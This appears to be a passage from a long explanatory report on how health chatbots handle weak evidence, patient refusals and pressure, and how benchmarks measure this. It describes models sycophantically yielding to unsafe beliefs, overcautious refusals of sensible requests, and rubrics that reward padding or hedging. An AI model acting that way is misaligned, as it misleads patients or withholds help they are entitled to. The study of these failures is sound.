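The chatbot could instead refuse, or say only that he should ask his doctor. The chatbots in the *BMJ Open* audit refused just two of 250 questions. Jeukendrup, who helped write the audit, suggests in *When AI gets health questions wrong* that refusing or deferring might sometimes have been safer. He has a point, because a fluent answer about an unproven cancer clinic could cost someone their savings and delay treatment that works.

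But refusals are unreliable. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* put each question to Gemini three times in identical words, and Gemini refused some questions once, some twice and some all three times. A chatbot that declines some questions because it is uncertain may also lead people to assume that it is sure about the rest.

Referral works well when a doctor can add something, such as an examination, a blood test or knowledge of the person's other medicines. The man with the muscle disease may know more about it than his local doctor, who might never have seen a case. A chatbot would help him more by naming a specialist center and writing a short summary for him to take to his appointment. Models are likely to be less accurate on obscure conditions, as GPT-5 was on rarely cited reviews, so the summary should link to the original case reports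 for the doctor to check.

"Ask your doctor" may not help someone who can't afford a doctor or faces a six-month wait. TechTarget's *Patients send 2M messages to ChatGPT. How can docs respond?* reports researchers' advice that clinicians acknowledge this lack of care and information before discussing what a chatbot told a patient. People in this position most need to know when waiting is unsafe, and chatbots don't always tell them. The editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites a study in which chatbots left out emergency precautions about miscarriage and suggested that heartburn was probably harmless without asking about the person's history.

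On balance, for most questions, an answer that describes the gap in the evidence is better than a refusal. A chatbot can still decline part of a request. For example, it might refuse to suggest a dose of an untested drug but explain everything else.

### One small trial of a supplement

A 35-year-old woman has migraines on about six days a month and asks whether a plant extract she saw advertised will prevent them. (The extract and its trial are invented.) The manufacturer funded the only trial, which randomly assigned 60 adults to the extract or a placebo for 12 weeks.

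In the extract group, 15 of 30 people at least halved their migraine days. In the placebo group, 9 of 30 did. The difference is 50% − 30% = 20 percentage points, or 20 more people helped per 100. The uncertainty around it depends on the size of the groups:

- standard error: √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.124
- 95% confidence interval: 20 ± (1.96 × 12.4), or about 4 fewer to 44 more people helped per 100

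That range includes both a slight harm and a benefit bigger than many prescription drugs offer. Under GRADE, imprecision alone could lower the certainty from high to low. The extract also tasted bitter and the placebo didn't, so many participants could guess what they were taking, which would lower the certainty further, to very low. If a trial ten times as large had found the same percentages, the interval would have been 12 to 28 more, and "it probably helps" might have been fair.

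None of the 30 people in the trial had a serious side effect. When a study of *n* people records no cases of a problem, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. For this trial that is 1 person in 10, so the result is very weak evidence of safety.

A chatbot could easily oversell this trial: "Yes, in a clinical trial people taking the extract were 67% more likely to halve their migraines." The arithmetic is right (50 ÷ 30 = 1.67). It could also reply, "There's no evidence that it works," which wrongly implies that researchers had tested the extract properly and found it useless. A calibrated answer might be:

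> "Nobody knows yet. The only trial had 60 people, and the company that sells the extract paid for it. Migraine days fell by at least half for 5 in 10 people taking it and 3 in 10 taking a placebo, but with so few people that difference could be chance. It might help a lot or not at all. No one had a serious side effect, but the trial was too small to show that it's safe. It costs about $25 a month. Several prescription drugs, including propranolol, have much better evidence for preventing migraines, and with six migraine days a month it's reasonable to ask about them. A sudden, severe headache unlike your usual ones needs emergency care, and so does a headache with new weakness, confusion, or a fever and stiff neck. Do you take any other medicines, and are you pregnant or trying to be?"

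The closing question matters because a trial of 60 adults is unlikely to have tested the extract in pregnancy or alongside her other medicines. If she is pregnant, the safest advice is not to take it. Pregnancy would also change which prescription drugs are suitable.

### A draft rule

This rule is an illustration.

> When the evidence is weak or missing, say which situation applies: nobody has studied the question, the studies can't settle it, good studies found no important effect, or good studies found harm. Don't write "no evidence" without explaining it. If the question is unsettled, report what the studies found and how large or small the effect could be, then the known harms, the cost and any better-supported option. Say when waiting would be unsafe. Don't treat a claim as established just because it appears in the question or on a seller's website. Suggest a clinician when one can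 add something, but still answer the question.

An answer fails if it calls an untested treatment ineffective, or if it quotes a percentage from one small trial without saying how many people took part. It also fails, less obviously, if it admits that the evidence is insufficient but still recommends the treatment as firmly as before, as the models in the spine study sometimes did. Testers can check for this by asking the same question about the migraine extract while changing the evidence from no trials to one small trial, a large trial showing no effect, and a large trial showing harm. Both the advice and the description of the evidence should change each time.

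## When a person wants something other than what is recommended

A person can understand a well-worded answer and still decide against what it recommends. The woman who had one kidney stone might skip the tablet because she hates blood tests, and the panel, which recommended it only conditionally, expected many people to decline. Even when a recommendation is strong, a few people will have good reasons to refuse. A chatbot that treated every departure from a guideline as a mistake would often argue with people who had chosen sensibly.

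The Guidelines International Network's *Strength of the recommendation* points out that a panel can only assume that most informed people would agree with its recommendation, and that patients may not share its members' experience or priorities. Someone's job, family or attitude to risk can be a good reason to decline a treatment that works.

Other departures rest on a false belief, and a few would injure the person. The table separates the cases.

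| What the person wants | Example | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|
| A different choice under a conditional recommendation | She skips the kidney stone tablet | Check that she knows the main benefit and harm, then help with her choice |
| To refuse strongly recommended care | A man at raised risk of a heart attack declines a statin | Say what refusing could cost, ask why, correct any factual error, then accept his decision |
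| Something contraindicated (unsafe for this person) or dangerous for anyone | Someone plans to take full doses of two cold remedies that both contain acetaminophen | Advise against it, explain the danger and offer a safer way to get relief |

Even with the kidney stone tablet, the chatbot should make sure that the woman hasn't misread the advice. GIN cites research in which members of the public often took a "weak" recommendation to mean that the treatment doesn't work.

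Urgency matters as well as the strength of the recommendation. A man with chest pain who refuses an ambulance may have only minutes to reconsider, whereas one who refuses a statin has years.

### What doctors owe a patient who disagrees

Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics (*Patient Rights*, 2022), a patient who is capable of making decisions may accept or refuse any recommended intervention. Patients should also be able to expect their doctor's view of the best course. A doctor who lists the options without saying which they think is best therefore falls short of the code.

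In *Decision making and consent*, the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, tells them to give reasons for a recommendation, describe the alternatives (including doing nothing), and put no pressure on the patient. If a choice seems out of character, the doctor may check that the patient has understood the facts. But the GMC doesn't let doctors assume that a patient lacks the capacity to decide merely because the decision looks unwise.

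ACP's *Look for reasons if patients refuse advice* (2014) recommends looking for the reason behind a refusal. This suits a chatbot well, because the right reply depends on the reason.

Patients have no right to receive whatever treatment they request. The AMA's *Medically Ineffective Interventions* (2022) tells doctors who face an inappropriate request to discuss the patient's goals, clear up misunderstandings and look for a plan that both can accept. If the doctor still thinks the treatment wouldn't help, the GMC says the doctor should not provide it, but should explain why and tell the patient about the right to a second opinion.

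GIN similarly advises explaining the reasons for a strong recommendation against a treatment instead of offering options. Most panels advise strongly against scans for back pain without warning signs, because scans don't improve outcomes and can lead to unnecessary treatment. Patients ask for scans anyway, partly because they feel dismissed without one. A chatbot that listed the advantages of having a scan and of not having one would wrongly imply that the panels found the two options balanced.

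These duties apply differently to a chatbot. A doctor can withhold opioids by refusing to prescribe them, at least for that visit, but a chatbot controls only what it writes, and people can buy many dangerous things without a prescription. A chatbot also can't examine anyone or phone next week to see how they are. So it has less basis than a doctor for insisting on a treatment, and more reason to explain a danger fully, because its explanation may be the only safeguard.

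### What decision aids achieve

A patient decision aid, such as a leaflet or website, explains a choice, gives the benefits and harms of each option and helps people work out what matters most to them. In *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, Stacey and colleagues (2024) reviewed 209 trials, with 107,698 participants, that compared these aids with usual care. Jenkins reports in *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review* that people who used an aid knew more, judged risks more accurately and saw a clearer match between their values and their choice. Consultations didn't become much longer.

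Trials of decision aids don't show whether people end up healthier. Jordan (2024) notes in *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* that there is too little evidence on whether people stick with the option they chose, and that no trial measured health outcomes linked to their preferences. The trials also didn't test chatbot answers, although these can have the same parts as a decision aid.

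Decision aids can be useful even when the recommendation is strong. GIN describes a German panel that wrote one about statins for people with coronary artery disease. The panel did so because it suspected that many older people on several drugs were being overtreated, and because it knew that some patients refused statins after wrongly blaming them for muscle pain. The same leaflet could help an older patient who has good reason to decline statins and a younger one who is refusing them by mistake.

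### A man declines a statin

Suppose a 55-year-old American with no heart disease has an 8% risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and a statin would cut that risk by a quarter. (Both figures are invented.)

- without a statin: 8 in 100 people like him have a heart attack or stroke
- with a statin: 8 × (1 − 0.25) = 6 in 100
- difference: 2 in 100 avoid one

Of the other 98, 92 would have been fine anyway and 6 have a heart attack or stroke despite the tablets.

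The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) gives the current American advice. According to EBSCO's summary, it calls a statin reasonable for people whose ten-year risk is between 3% and 5%, and recommends one from 5% to just under 10%, after a discussion with a clinician. The man's 8% puts him in the higher group, but the guideline uses the PREVENT risk calculator, so the chatbot should check that his figure came from it.

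He tells the chatbot that his doctor suggested a statin and that he'd rather not take it. It doesn't yet know why, so it might reply:

> "That's your decision. The American guideline does recommend a statin at your level of risk. Of 100 people like you, about 8 will have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years if they don't take a statin, and about 6 will if they do. Serious side effects are rare. What puts you off?"

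He might say that he has thought about it, and that 2 chances in 100 aren't worth taking a tablet every day. He has the numbers right, and no trial can determine how much a daily tablet should bother him.

> "That's a reasonable way to see it, and you can change your mind later. Not smoking, exercising and keeping your blood pressure down would also lower your risk. It's worth having your risk worked out again in a few years, because it rises with age. If you develop diabetes before then, it's worth asking about a statin sooner, since the guideline would recommend one whatever your score. Would you like help explaining this to your doctor?"

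This reply doesn't repeat the recommendation. He has heard it and understood it, so repeating it would only be pressure.

But he might instead say that statins wreck people's muscles, because his neighbor could hardly climb the stairs after starting one. In that case:

> "I can see why that worries you. But statins probably don't cause most of the muscle pain that people have while taking them. In trials, people taking a placebo had muscle pain about as often. Serious muscle damage can happen, but it's rare. If you had bad pain, your doctor could check for damage and change the dose or the drug. It's your decision, but does that make a difference to you?"

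The man decides whether to take the tablet, but its effect on muscles is a question of evidence. The chatbot corrects him once about that effect, then asks again whether he wants the tablet. He may still refuse, perhaps because his neighbor's muscle problems were never his main reason.

### How agreeing with people goes wrong

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Developers have rules against it, but it is still the most likely way for a rule about respecting choices to fail, because agreeing with a false belief can look like respecting a decision. For example, a chatbot that says "That makes sense, a lot of people avoid statins because of the muscle damage" sounds considerate but confirms something untrue. Training may contribute to sycophancy, since developers adjust models to produce answers that people approve of.

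Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested models with requests that made no sense, such as "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol." Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen. The models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. When told they could refuse and reminded to recall the facts about the drugs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 of the 50 and gave the right reason.

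The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini on 300 illogical requests paired with refusals. Before training, it refused 12 of 100 such requests about cancer drugs, and afterward it refused all of them. But it complied with only 15 of 20 sensible requests. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance, since the model explained its refusals. That judgment seems generous, because a chatbot that refused a quarter of reasonable requests would be little use. However, 20 requests are too few to establish the rate.

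Those models are old, and each request was a single message. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a patient keeps asking. In October 2025, 19 models played an emergency doctor, with the relevant guideline in their instructions. Over ten exchanges, a simulated patient pressed for something the guideline advised against. Models gave in to 44.0% of patients who wanted a CT scan for a migraine, 37.9% of those who wanted antibiotics for viral sinusitis and 27.2% of those who wanted opioids for back pain. It made little difference whether the patient expressed fear, cited a study or just insisted.

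So a model can be given the right recommendation and still abandon it. But the models ranged from never giving in to always giving in. Two held firm in all 75 of their conversations, although they were also instructed to be empathetic. The study didn't measure how kindly they refused.

Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, tracked the effect of pressure message by message. They wrote 600 conversations in which someone holds an unsafe belief and argues for it in five increasingly forceful messages. The table gives the share of replies, across 20 models, that supported the belief.

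| The person's message | Replies supporting the unsafe belief |
|---|---|
| Asks about it | 5.9% |
| Cites their own experience | 58.5% |
| Says friends or family agree | 39.0% |
| Cites an article, post or video | 73.4% |
| Demands agreement | 75.7% |

In the middle, 46.3% of the replies were too vague to classify, so the fall there isn't a recovery. These models would have looked fairly safe if the test had included only the opening question.

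An instruction not to be sycophantic lowered the overall rate from 58.0% to 43.9%. Even with such an instruction, GPT-OSS-120B gave safe answers to the first three messages about combining acetaminophen products, then agreed to the combination when the person cited outside evidence. GPT-5.4-Mini did best overall but still supported an unsafe belief at least once in half its conversations. Many of the 20 models were small, and the automated judge counted a reply as unsafe if it supported the belief at all, even with caveats. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how the leading models perform.

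Newer models are harder to persuade to accept a made-up diagnosis. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases in which a simulated patient argued for a wrong diagnosis without adding any symptoms. When the disease was invented, such as "Avernex syndrome", Gemma-3-27B accepted it in 50.0% of conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. When the wrong diagnosis was a plausible alternative, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted it in 10.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%.

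But models often dropped their own diagnosis without adopting the patient's. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a plausible alternative. Across all nine models, the leading diagnosis changed 65.0% of the time when a patient voiced mild doubt without naming a disease. Some of these changes may have done no harm, because many models get the harder cases wrong from the start. On the easier, exam-style cases, though, pressure towards a plausible wrong answer lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna by about 12 percentage points each. The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning modes, and the patients described their symptoms in clinical language, so results in ordinary use could differ.

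The most persuasive of the simulated patients claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had dismissed. Models adopted that patient's diagnosis 43.0% of the time.

Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, held a belief of this kind. The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, describes how he put off treatment for a slow-growing leukemia because he was convinced it had turned into a rare, aggressive cancer that the treatment would make worse. His oncologist saw no sign of this. Riley's evidence included a report from the AI search engine Perplexity, but a researcher whose work it cited couldn't recognise his own study in the summary. Riley eventually tried the treatment, but by then he was too frail to continue, and he died in December 2025.

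Manoranjan and colleagues write that AI convinced Riley. The newspaper's account is less definite. It doesn't reproduce his conversations, so it's unclear whether a chatbot gave him the idea or only supported it. His son doesn't think AI killed him, because Riley already distrusted doctors and might have refused treatment anyway. Riley had every right to refuse, but he was relying on bad information that looked like science.

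### When a chatbot should change its mind

A chatbot that never changed its advice would also be unsafe. If the man who declined the statin mentions that he has diabetes, the chatbot should immediately recommend the statin more firmly. A third refusal, however, doesn't change his 8% risk, so it shouldn't change the recommendation.

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used the records of 2,000 intensive care patients to study how models revise an estimate as a patient's condition changes. At several points in each stay, a model estimated the chance that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, once from the current data alone and once with its previous estimate as well.

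Showing Qwen3-8B, the main model, the earlier estimate made its new one less accurate in 46.2% of cases and more accurate in 30.3%. Average error rose in all eight models tested. With the patient's data unchanged, raising the supplied earlier estimate from 10% to 90% increased Qwen3-8B's new estimate by 26.2 percentage points. Strong signs of worsening raised the model's estimate by 45.2 points, while matching signs of improvement lowered it by 25.6.

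Nobody argued with the models, so this wasn't a test of sycophancy. The models were also small, and Qwen3-8B was barely better than chance at the task. Still, the results count against telling a model to stick to its first answer, an obvious fix for sycophancy, because that answer may already have too much influence. Warning Qwen3-8B that its earlier estimate might be wrong reduced that influence but made its errors slightly larger.

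Checking the revised estimates against the patient's data worked better. The researchers kept a revised estimate only if the patient's breathing measurements had clearly moved in the same direction, and otherwise used the estimate made from current data alone. This removed most of the harm, but only 5.6% of the revised estimates passed the check, and those were no more accurate on average than estimates made from current data alone.

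A chatbot could apply the same idea by checking for new information since its last answer. It has reason to reconsider the question from the beginning if there is a new symptom or test result, and to try to find and read any article the person mentions.

### The man who replaced salt with sodium bromide

Dangerous requests don't always look medical. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. For three months he instead used sodium bromide he had bought online.

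A man came to an emergency department believing his neighbor was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter; the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He recovered over three weeks in the hospital.

The man said he had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. Nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT wrote, because his doctors never saw the conversation. They inferred from the timing that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0, and they suspect that the swap was meant for some other purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

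The case therefore doesn't establish that ChatGPT told him to eat bromide, or that it was being sycophantic. He may never have mentioned food. If so, a rule about refusing dangerous requests would have helped only if it also required the model to ask about the user's purpose when a substance is safe for one use and poisonous for another.

*Diagnostic dilemma* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Live Science the company was training its products to prompt people to seek professional advice. That would help only if the model recognized a health question. Chatbots seem to have improved on the man's question about cutting salt. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) put it to four of them in October 2026, and none repeated the mistake, although he found that they left things out.

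### Persuade, inform or decline?

Persuasion could do a lot of good. If a chatbot persuaded 100,000 people with the man's 8% risk to take a statin for ten years, about 2,000 of them would avoid a heart attack or stroke. Nearly everyone who knows the facts wants strongly recommended care, so someone who refuses it may well have misunderstood something.

But the other 98,000 would take a tablet every day without that benefit, some of them against their own considered judgment. If the chatbot had the grade wrong, it would mislead people on the same scale. Pressure can also backfire. When Riley's son shouted at him about the Perplexity report, Riley became more certain that he was right. The GMC would let a doctor do little more than state the recommendation clearly and give the reason for it, and a doctor knows much more about the patient than a chatbot does.

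A developer might prefer a chatbot that only gives the figures. Decision aids, which have been tested in more than 200 trials, come close to this. The approach works well for conditional recommendations, but when a recommendation is strong, the person also needs to hear that a panel weighed those figures and strongly favored one option. Neutral figures are also of little help to someone with a false belief, since a man who thinks statins destroy muscle won't take one for a 2 in 100 chance of benefit.

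Declining makes most sense for dangerous requests, because a chatbot can't check who is asking or what they will do with the answer. If the information is available elsewhere, as people often object, that is a better argument for explaining a refusal than for complying. With both prompts in place, Llama3-8B refused 33 of Chen and colleagues' 50 drug requests without correctly explaining the problem. A user would still have thought that acetaminophen and Tylenol were different drugs, and could have taken both.

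A chatbot also shouldn't decline to help people because they refuse care. Someone determined to stop an antidepressant is safer if told that it's best to reduce the dose gradually, with a doctor's help, than if told only to keep taking it.

### A draft rule

This rule is an illustration.

A health chatbot should respect a person's choice without changing the facts to suit it. If the person declines something conditionally recommended, the chatbot should check that they know the main benefit and harm, then help with what they chose. If they decline something strongly recommended, it should state the recommendation and the possible consequences of refusing once, and ask why they are declining. It should correct any false belief, then accept their decision and say what should make them reconsider. If they want something dangerous, it should refuse to help with that part, explain the danger and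 offer a safer option. If an answer could be safe for one purpose and harmful for another, it should ask why the person wants it. The chatbot should change its advice when it learns something new, but not because the person repeats themselves or is annoyed.

A sycophantic chatbot would lower its estimate of a benefit, or raise its estimate of how common a side effect is, after the person objects. A chatbot would make the opposite mistake if it kept arguing with someone who had understood the figures and given a reason based on values. Testers can continue the statin conversation for several more messages. If the man only repeats that he doesn't want the tablet, the chatbot should still say that 2 in 100 people benefit. If he mentions diabetes, it should tell him that the case for a statin is now stronger, even though he has already said no.

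## Testing whether the rules work

Each draft rule came with signs of failure, but somebody has to look for them, and an overall score can hide them. A developer who saw only GPT-5.2's 91.5% adherence to the endoscopy guidelines would never have learned that it oversold most of the weak recommendations. Five things need separate tests:

- *Content:* whether the answer agrees with the recommendation and gets its facts right.
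- *Wording:* whether it is as firm as the grade allows, and no firmer.
- *Conflict:* whether it leads with the right body's advice when guidelines disagree, and explains the difference.
- *Pressure:* whether the advice holds when the person insists, and changes when they add a relevant fact.
- *Understanding:* what the person takes from the answer, and what they do next.

A chatbot can pass four of these and fail the fifth. The best-known benchmarks mostly test content.

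### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria for its 5,000 conversations. Each conversation has its own list of criteria, and each criterion carries points. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the answer's total points divided by the maximum available.

National Law Review's *HealthBench* lists seven themes. One of them, responding under uncertainty, covers about a fifth of the conversations, but not all of those concern weak evidence. A chatbot may be uncertain because the person left out their age or their other medicines, or because nobody has done the research.

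Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports disagreement in 22.5% of cases, based on 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. By the measure in HealthBench's own paper, physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and the original grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with them about as often.

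Missing information more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while whether research had settled the question made no difference. Physicians also disagreed less often about the chatbot's hedging (19.2%) than about whether it should have asked for more context (30.0%). They may well agree on how to answer a question that research hasn't settled, then, if it includes the person's age, history and country. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so fuller questions won't remove most of it.

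OpenAI's published scores run from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 67.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. On a harder subset, the same two models scored 0.0% and 46.2%.

HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026, with questions from clinicians. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that 190 physicians helped produce its 525 tasks, which the developers selected from 15,079 candidates. At least three physicians checked each task. In about a third of the tasks, the author was trying to make the model fail. Each criterion is worth −10 to +10 points, with negative points for unsafe behavior.

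| Task | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | Physicians without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a patient's care | 51.0 | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 64.1 | 32.1 |
| Medical research | 67.0 | 56.3 |

The physicians had relevant specialties, unlimited time and internet access. The scores are from launch, and OpenAI has released newer models since, so they are not a current ranking. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so a score of 51.0 doesn't mean that half the answers were wrong.

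*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark based on GRADE, objects that HealthBench has no formal link to the hierarchy of medical evidence. Physicians decided what to reward and how much, without giving reasons that others could check. An answer that turns a conditional recommendation into "you should" therefore loses points only if a physician wrote a criterion about it.

The criteria can distort the scores. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, looked at criteria in HealthBench Professional that bundle several requirements. For example, a criterion might give 6 points for mentioning "at least one of" the tablet's benefit, its harm and the strength of the recommendation. An answer that mentions only the benefit gets all 6. If three criteria worth 2 points each replace the bundle, the same answer gets 2. Splitting bundles of this kind lowered scores by up to 15.9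 points on the affected conversations, but the ranking of the six models stayed the same. Dixit and Hosseini note that a criterion's author may have intended the bundle.

Scores also depend on which model does the grading. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-31B scored one model 6.4 points lower than GPT-4.1 did on HealthBench's consensus criteria, but was more lenient on the criteria specific to each conversation. No single correction would make the two graders' scores comparable, so a developer comparing two versions of a rule should use the same grader for both.

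### When a rubric becomes a rule

Training a model on a rubric's scores makes high-scoring answers more likely. The rubric therefore acts as a behavioral rule, and its flaws can carry over into the model's answers.

Suppose a rubric for treatment questions gives 5 points for saying that the choice depends on the person, 3 for suggesting a clinician, 4 for the main benefit and 4 for the main harm. This suits the kidney stone tablet fairly well. But if the developer also uses it for a question about how to put a newborn down to sleep, "That's a personal choice, and your pediatrician can help" earns 8 points, while "On the back, because it lowers the risk of sudden infant death" earns 4. A model trained on those scores would learn to hedge about settled advice.

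The developer could fix this by making the criterion depend on the grade. An answer would earn 5 points if it is as firm as the recommendation and lose 5 points if it is noticeably firmer or weaker. The grader then needs the grade, which it should get from a checked record and not from memory.

Longer answers also tend to score higher on rubrics, because every extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. Scores rose by about 0.058, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each extra 1,000 characters. Some of the added text may have been useful, since the instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their length.

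HealthBench Professional subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. When OpenAI raised GPT-5.4's verbosity setting from low to medium, answers grew by about 1,300 characters and gained 3.9 points before the length penalty. The penalty for 1,300 characters above the 2,000-character threshold is 1,300 ÷ 500 × 1.47 = 3.8 points, which cancels nearly all of the gain. A model can still pad a short answer up to 2,000 characters without penalty.

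These results come from scoring finished answers, so they show what a rubric would reward. A developer would have to train a model with the rubric to learn how much the model's behavior changes.

### Tracing each point to its evidence

Med Evidence Bench, which Zhao and colleagues published in November 2026, provides the link to evidence that HealthBench lacks. It has 1,536 items in Chinese. Every criterion that contains a medical claim cites the supporting passage in a guideline, consensus statement or textbook, so when a guideline changes, an editor can find the criteria that relied on it. The underlying records keep certainty and strength in separate fields. The physicians who wrote the criteria also distinguished phrases such as "suggestive of" from "diagnostic of".

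| Task | Items | Scores of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about a named guideline | 319 | 0.975 to 0.997 |
| Short cases that state the clinical question | 852 | 0.292 to 0.658 |
| Laboratory reports with no stated question | 365 | 0.182 to 0.447 |

The score is the share of available points earned, and an item with a safety-critical error earns none. Almost perfect guideline knowledge is compatible with earlier results, in which models rarely named the guideline behind a recommendation. These questions named the guideline and offered a choice of answers, which is much easier than recalling a title.

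On the laboratory reports, the models earned 77.0% of the points for spotting the relevant information but only 16.5% for matching it to evidence and 16.0% for recommending what to do next. The 16.5% probably understates their ability, because an answer had to name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, to get those points, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. Zhao and colleagues defend the requirement because a named source lets a clinician check the answer. This is a good reason for the rule, but a developer who wants sources should ask for them in the system prompt before marking their absence as a failure.

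The models seldom made the safety errors on the benchmark's list, such as presenting conditional evidence as a definite diagnosis. The list covers only errors that the physicians anticipated. Each item allows a single reply, so the benchmark can't measure how a model responds to pressure.

Zhao and colleagues also checked their automated grader against three physicians on 1,296 judgments. They measured agreement with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The grader scored 0.930, and the physicians averaged 0.904 against one another. Both scored lowest when judging whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient. Testers of a rule about evidence will therefore probably need more human raters for that judgment than for simple facts.

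### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

A dispute in 2026 shows how much a test's design can affect its result. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 medical scenarios, each written in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. The team ran each of the 60 cases under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether there was a barrier to care, such as insurance. In each of the 960 answers, the chatbot chose among four levels of urgency.

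Half of the cases had a single correct level, set by three physicians.

| Correct level | Cases | Correct answers | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 35.2% | 64.8%, all too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6%, all not urgent enough |

Some summaries confuse the last two columns. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports ChatGPT Health's accuracy rates, 35% and 48%, as error rates. The mistake is easy to make because the abstract of the paper being summarized puts those two figures straight after a mention of dangerous failures.

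The 51.6% is 33 errors in 64 answers, all from two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right.

One reviewer raised this problem in the published *Peer Review File*, pointing out that the variations hardly changed the answers, so the researchers hadn't really tested the model 960 times. The reviewer also objected to making the model pick a letter, since it might hedge or set conditions if it could answer freely. The researchers replied that letters make scoring reproducible, and added the point to the paper's limitations. They also argued that real patients give less complete information, so ChatGPT Health would be unlikely to do better with them.

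OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios." A spokesperson said the product is meant for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions, according to Medical Economics.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six other models. On the four emergency cases, the models chose too low a level 17% of the time with the original prompt. That rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and allowed free answers. It was 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten messages with a letter.

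Every free answer that counted as a miss had advised same-day care, often with instructions to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or symptoms returned. The automated judges had to reduce that advice to one letter, and they chose the one for care within 24 to 48 hours. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had argued in an earlier version that natural conversation restores the models' performance. They withdrew that general claim after the fuller test, in which free answers to the rewritten messages did slightly worse overall.

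The 52% figure isn't a reliable estimate of the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses. But the replication doesn't show that the product is safe either, because the researchers tested general models instead. The two teams also disagree about the right answer in the asthma case, which a different prompt can't resolve. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that no experienced clinician would delay care, while the physician who audited the replication didn't think that the emergency department was the only defensible answer.

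The study's matched comparisons revealed a difference that a single average would have hidden. In one case, a man described suicidal thoughts. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when he gave only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when he added normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on his risk.

Tests should also report results for high-risk cases separately. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of respiratory cases overall but 8.0% of the high-risk ones. The rates were 9.3% and 16.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 13.3% and 22.0% for Grok 4.1. There were only 50 high-risk cases, so the exact rates for that group are uncertain.

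### When members of the public use the chatbot

A correct answer helps only if someone can get it out of the chatbot and use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK invented medical scenarios and asked them to respond as if they were at home. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual method, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge. They named the conditions they had considered and chose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

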